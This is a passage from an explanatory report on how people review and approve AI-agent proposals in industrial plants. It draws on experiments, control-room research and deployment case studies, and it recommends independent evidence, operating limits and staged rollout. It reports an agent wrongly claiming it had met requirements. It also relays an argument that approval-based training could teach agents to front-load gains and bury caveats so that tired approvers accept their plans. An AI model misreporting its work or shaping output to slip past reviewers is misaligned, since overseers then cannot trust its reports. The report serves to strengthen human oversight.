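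Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks the new display put next to completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the display also showed one when the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement.

A simulation report can mislead in the same way. "Arm clears guard ✓" describes a model in which the guard may be two centimetres from its real position, but it looks like a fact about the plant. The tick would be safer to rely on if the report also gave the date when someone last measured the guard. Many participants in the third study opened a browser and did the task again themselves, which an approver at a plant can't do.

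### Three causes of failure

People in these experiments missed errors for at least three reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Cause | Example at station 2 | Remedies that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The approver has signed 50 harmless speed changes and doesn't read the next one | Fewer requests, approval of whole plans, breaks, planted errors |
| Missing information | The report doesn't mention the conveyor's timer | Listed assumptions, questions about them, tests of specific risks |
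| Lack of knowledge | The approver thinks that grip force rises in proportion to speed | Training, a qualified approver, practice without AI |

The remedy for habituation is to send approvers fewer requests, so that each one has a reasonable chance of mattering. The effect of reminding people that errors occur may fade quickly. In the Python experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect may be weaker than it looks. If reminders do fade this quickly, telling approvers about last month's accident would do little to help them find an error in the fortieth proposal of a shift.

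Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into an agent's output and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. A plant would have to ensure that a test proposal could never reach a controller, even if approved. It would also need to tell approvers in general terms that it runs such tests. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff.

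If information is missing, even an alert expert can only guess. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent's final answer did not have to reveal that one price was an estimate. The remedy is to show what the agent assumed, what it looked for and failed to find, and which requirements nobody has tested. At least some of this should come from a source other than the agent, because an agent without information about the conveyor's timer won't list it as an assumption.

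Lack of knowledge is the hardest problem to fix quickly. In the Python experiment, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but didn't understand the result.

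An approver at station 2 could make the same mistake. Suppose a force-gauge test shows that the gripper can withstand 1.7 times the present force, but the faster arm would need 1.96 times. An approver who assumes that force rises in proportion to speed would expect the arm to need only 1.4 times and would approve the change. More time or a better display of the same number wouldn't correct that assumption. The plant needs an approver who understands the mechanics, or a second signature from someone who does.

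Planted errors can help show why an approver misses errors. If the approver finds an error in the first proposal of the day but misses a similar one in the fortieth, the likely cause is habituation. If the approver misses it early in the day too, the plant can add the relevant test result to the documents. If the approver then finds the error, they lacked information. If they still miss it, they probably lack the knowledge to interpret the result.

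### Does approving AI work make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think that the longer people supervise agents, the less able they are to notice a mistake or take over. They summarise this as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that judging an agent's work takes the skills needed to do it, and that people keep those skills by using them, which they have fewer chances to do when an agent does the work.

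Mitchell and colleagues also suggest, without measuring it, that training could reinforce the decline. Developers often train AI models on human feedback, which can include whether users approved the model's work. A tired approver tends to accept plans that are confident and easy to skim. If developers count those approvals as successes, the model learns to write more plans like that, even if nobody intends it, and careful review becomes even less likely. At a plant, such an agent might learn to put the 27 percent gain in the first line of its proposal and the twin's valid range in the last.

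Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to keep people attentive and skilled. Approvers could write down their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't influence them, and regularly do some of the underlying work without AI. At station 2, an engineer might estimate the safe arm speed by hand before opening the agent's proposal. Mitchell and colleagues also want organisations to ensure that whoever approves a change doesn't benefit from approving it. For example, a production manager with a bonus for output would not be responsible for approving a faster arm.

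They answer three objections. One is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say people still need the attention and skill to use them. The third study of the web agent supports this reply, since the clearer display didn't help people reject more wrong answers. Another objection is that better-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety rules require oversight now.

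The best objection to their argument is that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. But the Python experiment gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their solutions had actually performed. They checked about as often as before, but their tests were better targeted and they understood the results better. People who often delegated work to AI agents also did no worse than people who rarely did, whereas one would expect them to do worse if using agents had already damaged their judgment.

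Neither finding is conclusive. Participants improved within a single session, after learning that the tasks could contain traps, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed. The comparison of frequent and occasional users relies on 36 people's descriptions of their own habits. Mitchell and colleagues' claim concerns months or years of use, and none of the four experiments lasted that long. If the fall from 17 percent to 5 percent in Anthropic's test was habituation, it shows attention fading within one session, which a break might reverse, rather than a lasting loss of skill.

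If people adapt mainly through feedback, a plant has to provide it. An approver who signs 40 proposals a shift and never hears the results cannot learn which decisions were wrong. The plant could send each approver the measured result of every deployed change next to the prediction they accepted.

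## What is known from control rooms and production planning

In the four experiments on AI agents, people judged work that wasn't part of their own jobs. Control-room operators and production planners might find more errors, because they are trained, know the equipment and have to deal with the results. Researchers have studied operators and planners for decades, mostly with older kinds of automation.

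### How automation removes practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew on studies of process plants and aircraft cockpits. A mostly automated process still needs someone to watch it and take over when it fails, but automation removes the practice this person needs. Experienced operators move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has watched screens for years may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual.

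Knowledge fades in a similar way, because people develop it by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations couldn't be expected to have. Most of those operators will have retired by now.

A supervisor also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time. An approver at station 2 could watch the line for half an hour before signing, if the plant allows it.

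Checking a computer's decisions is harder still, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". If engineers can fully specify how to make a decision, a computer can make it faster and consider more factors than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. But if the plant uses a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why human judgment should decide which results to accept.

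An approver has a better chance of checking a plan before it is deployed, because they can take longer than the computer did and ask for another simulation. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it, which is a reason not to limit an approver to three minutes per proposal.

But more checking isn't always better. She cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

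Her remedies included a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, she wanted it to use methods and a pace they could follow, even if that made it less efficient. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is another reason to tell approvers if planted errors are used.

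Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier research. It doesn't measure how quickly a supervisor's skills fade, or how much practice would preserve them.

### Operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested AI recommendations on a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They divided 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups of 23, and analysed data from 87 of them. The first group had a basic alarm system, and the second had one that filtered out less important alarms. The third had the filtered alarms and written procedures on the screen, and the fourth had both of these plus AI recommendations.

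The AI used equations for the plant's physics, not a language model, to detect a fault, estimate what would happen over the next ten minutes and choose the actions with the best expected outcome. When the flow of nitrogen into the methanol tank dropped, for example, it recommended switching the valve to manual and gave a new value for the flow. The operator decided whether to do this.

Comparing the third and fourth groups shows what the AI added:

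| Fault | Difficulty | Significant differences with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Low | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, better overall performance |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Medium | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, less serious consequences |
| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | High | More alarms acknowledged |

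In the group's first analysis of the experiment, people with AI took an average of 107 seconds to switch the nitrogen valve to manual in the pressure fault, while people without it took 276. But in all three cases, the AI made no significant difference to the share of people who failed to control the fault.

In the hardest scenario, the cooling fault, operators may have done worse with AI. They had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague repaired the cooling system. Amazu and colleagues define "response time" in this scenario as how long the operator succeeded, so longer is better. The average was 680 seconds with AI and 788 without. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but it gives no reason to think that the AI helped.

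### Less effort, and perhaps less understanding

In questionnaires, operators who had the AI also reported less frustration, but about the same overall workload. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) compared physical signs of effort in 41 participants. Pupils were significantly smaller in the group with AI, which usually indicates less mental effort. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating were not significant. According to the abstract, the benefit was greatest in complex situations, but there was no significant difference between the three faults in the pupil data.

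Less effort could mean that the AI spared operators a search through long procedures, or that they thought less about the plant. The research group tested this by interrupting participants with questions about what the plant was doing and what it would do next. In the first analysis, people with AI scored lower on awareness, and the researchers suspected that these participants had relied too much on the advice. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), which is based on the same simulator, reports that awareness increased with AI. The two analyses seem to share many participants, so the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers measured awareness. Until someone resolves it, the experiment doesn't show whether advice makes operators understand a plant less.

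Most of these participants had never worked in a control room. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also used novices in three large experiments on control-room tasks. It then ran a fourth with formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator to check whether the earlier findings applied to them. The formaldehyde experiment needs a similar check with experienced operators.

The experiment also used a system from before 2025. A language model could answer an operator's questions about its advice, and those answers might improve the operator's understanding or make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a language model.

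### When the advice is wrong

None of the three faults in the formaldehyde experiment came with deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether operators would have noticed any.

*Shadow operator* (2023) tested whether people would notice an automated operator's wrong decisions and take control, but with only two novice operators. The automated operator raised or lowered the output of a simulated plant that separates air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. It did this in three tasks, and at some point began to make wrong decisions. In every case, at least 114 seconds passed between the first wrong decision and the takeover. The novice who had trained with the automated system took over earlier and scored higher than the one who hadn't. With one person in each condition, the difference could be due to talent rather than training.

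A wrong decision took a while to affect the plant, and until then the operators had little to notice. An approver who reviews a plan before deployment has no plant response to watch and depends on a simulation to show the plan's effect.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a larger test, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses used AI predictions to judge which patients would need urgent care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent. When the AI was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100 percent, presumably because they often judged the wrong patients to be urgent. This happened even when the display included data that contradicted the prediction. Twelve licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience protects people from this error.

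*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a more general experiment in which people used an automated aid in a task scored by how far they missed a target. They followed correct advice in 75 percent of trials and wrong advice in 68 percent, so they barely distinguished correct advice from wrong. Their stated trust in the aid explained only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed it. A plant that asks its approvers how much they trust an AI agent would therefore learn little about how often they accept the agent's plans.

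### Does a familiar task help?

The best evidence that it does comes from comparing studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked at research on automation bias, the tendency to accept automated outputs too readily. Nine studies found it and four didn't. All four that didn't had experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of those that found clear evidence used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing tasks unlike their normal work. Three studies with experts on familiar tasks did find automation bias, but the evidence for it was much weaker. (The survey's categories add up to ten studies with automation bias, not nine, so at least one of its counts is wrong.)

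The survey suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to review the advice properly. If so, approvers in factories may review it more carefully, because they have a reason to care. But expertise, incentives and the kind of task all differed between the studies, so it's hard to tell which of them mattered. The survey also notes that automation bias may be stronger when people have to make predictions, because prediction is difficult. Approving a speed at which station 2 has never run requires a prediction, even from someone who has worked beside the arm for ten years.

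The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when they had a favourable attitude to AI, and when a correction took extra work. A plant creates the same problem if it lets approvers accept a proposal with one click but requires a written explanation for a rejection.

### Alarm limits, and why a plan takes longer to judge

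Plants already have a benchmark for how many demands one operator can handle. It appears in two alarm management guides, the International Society of Automation's standard ISA-18.2 and the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association's publication EEMUA 191. In both, an average of about one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable for one operator, and about two every ten minutes is the most an operator can manage in the long run. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as an alarm flood.

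The formaldehyde experiment gives some support for reducing alarms. During the flood, operators whose system filtered alarms made significantly fewer errors than those without it, and kept the reactor going for longer. The longer time is an advantage by Amazu and colleagues' own definition, although they present it as a drawback. The comparison between the two groups involved 31 statistical tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The result for time (p = 0.002) is therefore harder to dismiss as chance than the result for errors (p = 0.034).

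An approver with two hours for reviews in an eight-hour shift can fully check only six of 40 proposals. The alarm standard of one every ten minutes, or 48 a shift, would suggest that all 40 are easy to handle.

An alarm reports a condition, such as low pressure in a tank, for which engineers should already have worked out the response. The operator has to notice the alarm, confirm it and act, while someone approving an automated plan has to judge whether the proposed response is right, including its effects on equipment that the plan doesn't mention. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* treats advice on a response as a higher degree of automation than an alarm, because the advice supports the choice of action as well as the analysis of the situation. Such advice leaves the operator with more to check, although it reduces how much they have to work out themselves.

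An operator's oversight also shows up sooner than an approver's. A missed low-pressure alarm stays on the screen while the pressure keeps falling, but an approver who overlooks the conveyor's 12-second timer gets no warning until the line runs at its new speed and starts to lose track of parts.

An operator who handles both alarms and proposals has even less time. If six alarms arrive each hour and each takes three minutes, the operator has 42 minutes left. That is enough for two full checks of a proposal, but alarms would interrupt each check about twice. Bainbridge mentions research showing that operators need time to switch between monitoring and controlling. Switching between alarms and a simulation report is probably no easier, so two checks an hour is optimistic.

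### Warehouse packers who chose a different box

Experiments on how people use advice usually have a known right answer. At work, people also change automated plans that may or may not be wrong, and company records sometimes show the results.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, where an algorithm told packers which items to put in which box, and in what order. Packers departed from its instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, which made packing slower on average. In slides about the study, Christina Imdahl adds that when packers switched boxes, they chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, and that packing time rose by 50 percent. Some of that increase may be because packers switch boxes mainly when a package is already awkward to pack.

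Sun and colleagues found two reasons for the switches. Sometimes packers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution. For example, a packer might see that a coat could be squashed into a smaller box. In other cases the prescribed solution was too complex. A set of items may fit a small box only in one exact arrangement, and a packer who can't find it will use a bigger box.

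The researchers then changed the algorithm rather than the way the packers worked. The new version predicted which packages people would move to a larger box and adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new version. Sun and colleagues report that, among the packages predicted to be moved, switches to larger boxes fell from 29.5 to 23.8 percent and average packing time fell by 4.5 percent. The old version's plans were better on paper but worked less well in practice because they assumed that people could carry them out perfectly.

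A production schedule can allow too little time for a task. If it gives an operator at station 3 ten seconds to change a screwdriver bit, the operator will fall behind or ignore the schedule. Repeated departures from the schedule at the same step are a reason to check the schedule first.

### Forecasts, orders and prices

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies. Software produced each forecast, and planners could then adjust it. In three of the companies, the adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

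Planners probably need a reason to make a large adjustment, such as a sales promotion that is missing from the software's data. They may make small ones in response to random variation, or to feel in control. On the three-station line, a planner who cuts next week's forecast by a third because a customer has cancelled is adding information, but one who raises it by 2 percent because last week was busy probably isn't.

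In retail, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) found that store managers postponed orders when software recommended ordering, and rushed to order when it didn't. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ran two field experiments at a large European online retailer, with about 700,000 products. Some human changes to automated prices improved results and others harmed them. Software could predict which changes were likely to help, so the company could keep those and block the rest.

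That approach needs many similar decisions with measurable results. Unlike an online shop, a plant that changes its control code a few times a year doesn't have enough of them. Software trained on so few cases could easily block an engineer who had noticed a real danger.

These studies cover forecasts, orders and prices, where a mistake costs money and someone can usually correct it the next day. No comparable field experiment seems to exist on production schedulers who change a schedule written by AI.

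### The value of local knowledge

Counting overrides can give the wrong idea of their value. Suppose people at the three-station line change 50 automated plans in a year. Ten of the changes each prevent a loss of 100 parts, and the other 40 each lose 15 parts for no good reason. Four out of five overrides do harm, but the total effect is

10 × 100 − 40 × 15 = 400

parts gained. A plant that banned overrides because most of them were mistakes would lose those 400 parts. If it could prevent half of the bad overrides and keep all the good ones, it would gain 700.

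Checking an automated plan can start with asking people for information the system doesn't have. For example, the operator beside station 3 could mention the crooked covers, and someone could then count them and add the straightening work to the simulation. An objection such as "I don't like the look of it" is harder to use, but it may still come from experience and deserve a visit to the line.

Managers at Amazon's warehouses have described similar gaps in a program that recommends how many people to assign to each job. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, some said the program recommended staffing cuts after a brief drop in the number of packages, or moved workers away from urgent areas. One asked whether it accounted for some workers being much better suited to a particular physical job than others. Amazon planned to enforce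 the program's recommendations more strictly. The newsletter repeats complaints from managers who had been bypassing the program and gives no measurements of whether they or the program did better.

### Factory inspectors who could see where the AI was looking

Human checking improved in at least one experiment with factory workers. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers at an electronics factory to decide whether products were defective. All of them saw an AI system's assessment of each product, and some also saw a heatmap, which used colour to mark the areas that most influenced the assessment.

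Across 9,600 assessments, workers with heatmaps scored 7.7 percentage points higher than those without (95 percent interval 3.3 to 12.0). The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective products workers caught and the share of good products they passed. With this measure, workers can't score well by passing everything when defects are rare. In a second experiment, radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-rays improved by 4.7 points.

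The heatmap helped people check the AI against what they could see themselves. If the heatmap highlighted a speck of dust, a worker who knew the product could overrule the AI. The green ticks in the web-agent experiment, by contrast, were based on the agent's own account.

For the arm at station 2, the nearest equivalent might be a drawing that marks where the gripper comes closest to the guard, so someone can measure that gap on the line. A drawing would help less with the conveyor's timer, because nobody can mark a problem that the model leaves out. Also, an inspector can see a defect on a circuit board when making a decision, but the effects of a plan come later.

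### Why a working plant is hard to study

No published study seems to have measured how well people decide whether to approve AI-written control changes in a working plant. There is also little research on related questions. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that AI can now diagnose faults well but that there has been little discussion of how to present its results to operators.

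One practical obstacle is that serious errors should be rare. Suppose one proposal in 50 contains one, and an approver fully checks six proposals a shift. To estimate the approver's detection rate to within about 14 percentage points, researchers would need around 50 faulty proposals. They would have to observe

50 × 50 / 6 ≈ 417

shifts, more than a year's work, and someone else would have to find the errors that the approver missed. A plant could get an answer sooner by giving its own engineers past proposals with known outcomes, mixed with proposals that contain planted errors.

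## Combining simulation, approval and limits on the plant

When a plant simulates every change and then asks a person to approve it, the approval can add much less protection than it seems to. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 plans, 50 of them harmful, and the twin rejects 40 of the harmful ones. If the approver has other evidence and catches 60 percent of the remaining 10, four harmful plans reach the line. If the approver judges only from the twin's output, all 10 may get through, because the output looks good for every one of them.

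### When two checks miss the same plans

The chance that a harmful plan gets past both checks is

P(both miss) = P(twin misses) × P(approver misses, given that the twin missed).

The first factor is 10/50, or 0.2. If the approver has independent evidence, the second factor is 0.4, so 8 percent of harmful plans get through. If the approver depends entirely on the twin, the second factor can be 1, in which case 20 percent get through.

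An approver's overall detection rate doesn't determine the second factor. Suppose an approver is tested on all 50 harmful plans and finds 30. That is also 60 percent, but the 20 misses could include all 10 plans that the twin passed, or none of them. Testing approvers only on plans that a twin has wrongly passed would be more informative.

The 60 percent detection rate may also be too high. Participants in the Python experiment caught 39 percent of silent defects, and at that rate about six of the 10 would reach the line. If the agent keeps searching until the twin accepts a plan, more of the accepted plans will be ones the twin overrates.

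### Evidence that doesn't come from the twin

Evidence is independent of the twin if it would look different when the twin is wrong. For the faster arm at station 2, the approver has four main sources:

- **Plant records.** A maintenance log might show that the gripper already drops covers on humid days. Records that engineers used to fit the twin are less helpful, because a thermometer that reads three degrees high misleads the twin and the approver alike.
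- **A visit to the line.** The approver can measure the gap between the arm and the guard, and may see the operator straightening crooked covers. But nobody can watch the arm at a speed at which it has never run.
- **A second model.** An engineer can weigh a cover, measure its friction and calculate the grip by hand. A second simulation that copies the friction coefficient of 0.6 from the first will repeat its mistake.
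- **Experience of similar changes.** If a neighbouring line sped up the same kind of arm last year, its engineers know what went wrong. This is less useful if their covers were dry and these are oily.

Some proposed designs rely on the twin for almost everything. In *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, an industry group's proposal from February 2026, Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want agents to propose actions and something else to validate them before they are carried out. That separation makes sense, but they have the digital twin do the validating, and the twin also supplies the agent with the state of the plant. They see this as an advantage because engineers can correct a limit once and every agent will use the new value, but a wrong value would spread just as easily.

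*An Architecture for Integrating Large Language Models with Digital Twins*, by Xia, Jazdi and Weyrich, puts the twin in a similar position. The twin describes the plant to a language model and passes the model's commands back. Human validation is one of the design's safeguards, and it would help most if the person looked at something besides the twin's display.

### Limits that hold whatever a plan asks for

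*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) distinguishes an AI that is safe from one that people use safely. Even if a plant can't prove that the AI is safe, it can aim for safe use by adding limits that depend on neither the AI nor the approver.

Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency has published diagrams of such arrangements in refineries and chemical plants. They accompany the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. In the diagrams, the AI has one set of inputs, a rule-based mechanism that can correct its output has another, and safety systems such as interlocks have a third. If the inputs come from different sensors, a faulty reading in the AI's data needn't affect the other two.

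Three kinds of limit stop different things:

| Limit | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety function: a gate switch cuts power to the arm | The arm moving while someone is inside the guard | Dropped covers, cracked housings, and hazards that have no safety function |
| Operating envelope: station 2 must take 13 to 15 seconds | A request for 10 seconds | A poor choice within the range |
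| Rate limit: the oven's power may change by 10 watts a minute | A sudden jump from 300 to 600 watts | A climb to 600 watts over half an hour |

A separate safety function has its own controller and sensors, so a plan that rewrites the arm's program can't switch it off. But the function may still rely on something the plan changes, such as the arm's stopping time. Suppose a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, stops the arm when someone reaches through. If a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 0.48 metres from the danger. If the plan makes the arm move 1.4 times as fast, with the same braking force, the arm takes 0.42 seconds to stop and the curtain must be at least 0.67 metres away. A curtain installed at 0.48 metres would then be too close, even though it still worked as designed.

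An operating envelope is the range of values within which the plant may run, whatever a plan specifies. The controller compares each request with a stored minimum and maximum. It can reject a request outside the range or replace it with the nearest permitted value. Rejecting the whole plan is safer if the plan has several parts. If the controller held the arm at 13 seconds but accepted a shorter timer for the conveyor, the line would run with a combination that nobody had simulated. The agent must also not have permission to edit the limits.

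A plan can stay within every limit and still ruin the product. Suppose the limits allow an oven to cure glue at 120 to 140 degrees for 20 to 30 minutes. Twenty minutes at 120 degrees might leave the glue soft, and 30 minutes at 140 might make it brittle. A rule that links temperature and time could prevent both problems, if someone at the plant knows the right rule. Otherwise, an inspector or a customer finds the bad parts later.

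Rate limits give people and slower safeguards time to react. They usually need to be looser in the safe direction, since an operator with an overheating oven can't wait half an hour for the power to fall.

If the AI acts without an operator's approval, the plant may also need a warning system for unfamiliar conditions. In one of the Japanese examples, from the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks, the AI's output goes straight to the plant. The system has to keep its commands within a safe range and report when conditions are outside those it was trained on. These are goals, and the example includes no test results.

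Limits of this kind leave fewer harmful plans for the approver to catch. Suppose six of the 10 harmful plans that the twin passed include values outside the envelope. The controller blocks those six, whatever the simulation showed. An approver who works independently of the twin and catches 60 percent of the other four would miss 1.6 on average, while one who relies on the twin may miss all four.

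### Releasing a change in stages

A plant can start with narrow limits and widen them as it learns how the new logic behaves. Each stage also adds evidence about the twin:

| Stage | What engineers learn about the twin | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| The new logic runs but can't act | Whether the twin predicts the plant under its present control | How the plant responds to the new commands |
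| It advises, and an operator enters the values | Whether the twin predicts the effect of advice that operators accept | The effect of advice that they reject |
| It acts within narrow limits | Whether the twin is right about all commands in that range | What happens outside the range |
| Engineers widen the limits | Whether the twin's errors grow in less familiar conditions | The effects of rare faults and slow wear |

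Engineers often call the first stage shadow mode, which is unrelated to a digital shadow. It is cheap and safe but, like past records, it can't test predictions about settings that nobody has used. The advisory stage tests some of these predictions, but operators tend to reject the strangest suggestions, which may be the ones where the twin's predictions are least accurate.

When engineers widen the limits, they should measure how close the plant comes to failing as well as whether it fails. The gripper at station 2 could hold the cover at 13, 12 and 11 seconds per part and then drop it at 10, so three successful steps would give no warning. A camera that measures how far the cover shifts in the gripper might give one if the shift grows before the cover falls.

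The plant also needs a rollback procedure that someone has tested. For station 2, this means restoring the arm's speed and the conveyor's timer together and measuring how long that takes. A good time to practise is while the limits are still narrow, because the old and new settings are close and a failed attempt does little harm.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has described how a chemical plant in Yokkaichi went through these stages. The plant belonged to JSR and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, and uses a distillation column to separate it from substances with similar boiling points. Changes in the weather disturbed the column so much that ordinary automatic control didn't work for two of its valves, and operators set them by hand.

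The new controller uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and doesn't use a language model. According to Yokogawa (2022), it learned on a simulator that engineers built from the plant's design information. The simulator was a digital model under the data-flow test because it didn't need live data from the plant.

The companies next tried the controller on past operating data, to see whether it was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then gave it live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. At this stage, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators typed the controller's suggested valve settings into the control system themselves.

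From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI set the valves directly. The plant kept its existing interlocks, and staff had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa says that the products met their standards and that people had to do little more than monitor the process.

One employee recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Staff say they could always switch it off and return to normal control, but the calls suggest that some operators weren't sure they were allowed to. A plant should make this clear before an AI first acts. Normal control of these two valves was manual, so switching back depends on a skill that operators now have less chance to practise.

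Thirty-five days is also a short test. If the AI caused no serious fault in that time, and the daily chance of one was constant, that chance could still be as high as 8.2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, or about one fault every 12 days. A full year without a serious fault would lower the upper limit to 0.8 percent a day, or about three faults a year.

The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials would formally adopt the system after almost a year of operation. The announcement reports no problems, despite outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. It also says the same AI model could still be used after engineers modified the plant during the shutdown. Yokogawa's later article says a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022. Both statements could be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced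 it anyway. In that case, most of the year's results would come from the new version, so they would be weak evidence that the old one worked on the modified plant.

The companies claim that the AI uses 40 percent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. This figure does not refer to the whole plant's consumption. No independent measurement seems to be public.

Government documents confirm other parts of the account. Japan's economy ministry, METI, includes the project in a collection of subsidised cases, and describes the training on a simulator, the safety assessment, the advisory stage and the final aim of automatic control. METI expects the project to save about 70 person-days of work a year. In the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's example, the system also gives advice and people decide whether to use it. Neither document reports results from the period of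 direct control.

As with PepsiCo's throughput figure, the controller's success doesn't show how accurate the simulation was, because the companies don't seem to have published the simulation's predictions. A controller that corrects itself using live readings can work well even if it was trained on an inaccurate simulation.

In three phases, several of Yokogawa's AI agents took over acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) says each phase added sections of the process, so the plant expanded the area under AI control rather than the range of one setting. Engineers again trained the agents on a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa reports that the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 percent less power. It called these results initial and said a detailed evaluation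 was still under way. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* repeats the company's announcement and doesn't independently confirm the results.

### Proving that control code follows a rule

Software can check control code before any of these stages. Simple checkers look for common mistakes, such as a variable that the program reads before giving it a value. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a program has a stated property in every case the proof covers. For station 2, an engineer might require that, in every scan cycle,

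gate open → motor off.

Testing every case is rarely possible. A program with 40 on-off inputs has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations in a single scan cycle. Testing them all at a million a second would take almost 13 days. The program also stores values from one cycle to the next, which multiplies the number of cases.

The model checker is a common tool for formal verification. It treats the program as a set of states with moves between them, and uses logic to rule out large groups of states at once. It either proves that the program can't break a given rule or produces a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that makes the program break it. Engineers can replay the counterexample in virtual commissioning. With a large program or many timers, the model checker may run out of time or memory and finish without a result.

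A proof holds only under its assumptions. With the conveyor's 12-second sensor timer, a model checker can prove that the program registers every part if parts always arrive more than 12 seconds apart. If parts may arrive 10 seconds apart, the checker finds a counterexample in which they arrive at 0 and 10 seconds. After the arm speeds up, the first proof is still mathematically correct, but it no longer applies to the line. A plant therefore needs to record each proof's assumptions and check new proposals against them.

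A proof also depends on the specification, the list of rules that the program must follow. The rule about the gate refers to the signal from the gate's switch, so if the switch sticks in the closed position, the program can obey the rule while the gate is open. A specification can also leave out something essential. For example, a program that never starts the motor obeys every rule about when the motor must be off, so engineers add a requirement that each part eventually leaves the station.

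Automated plan checkers have similar limits. They can confirm that the gripper closes before the arm lifts, or that a machine is free when a part arrives. The Stuttgart plan that used a laser instead of paint to put a logo on a nameplate could pass such a check, unless the specification required paint.

If an AI agent writes both the code and the specification, it can misread a request and put the same mistake in both, and the proof will succeed despite the mistake. It is safer for an engineer to write the rules in the specification, or at least approve them. This can also save time, because an engineer can check ten short rules once and apply them to hundreds of later changes.

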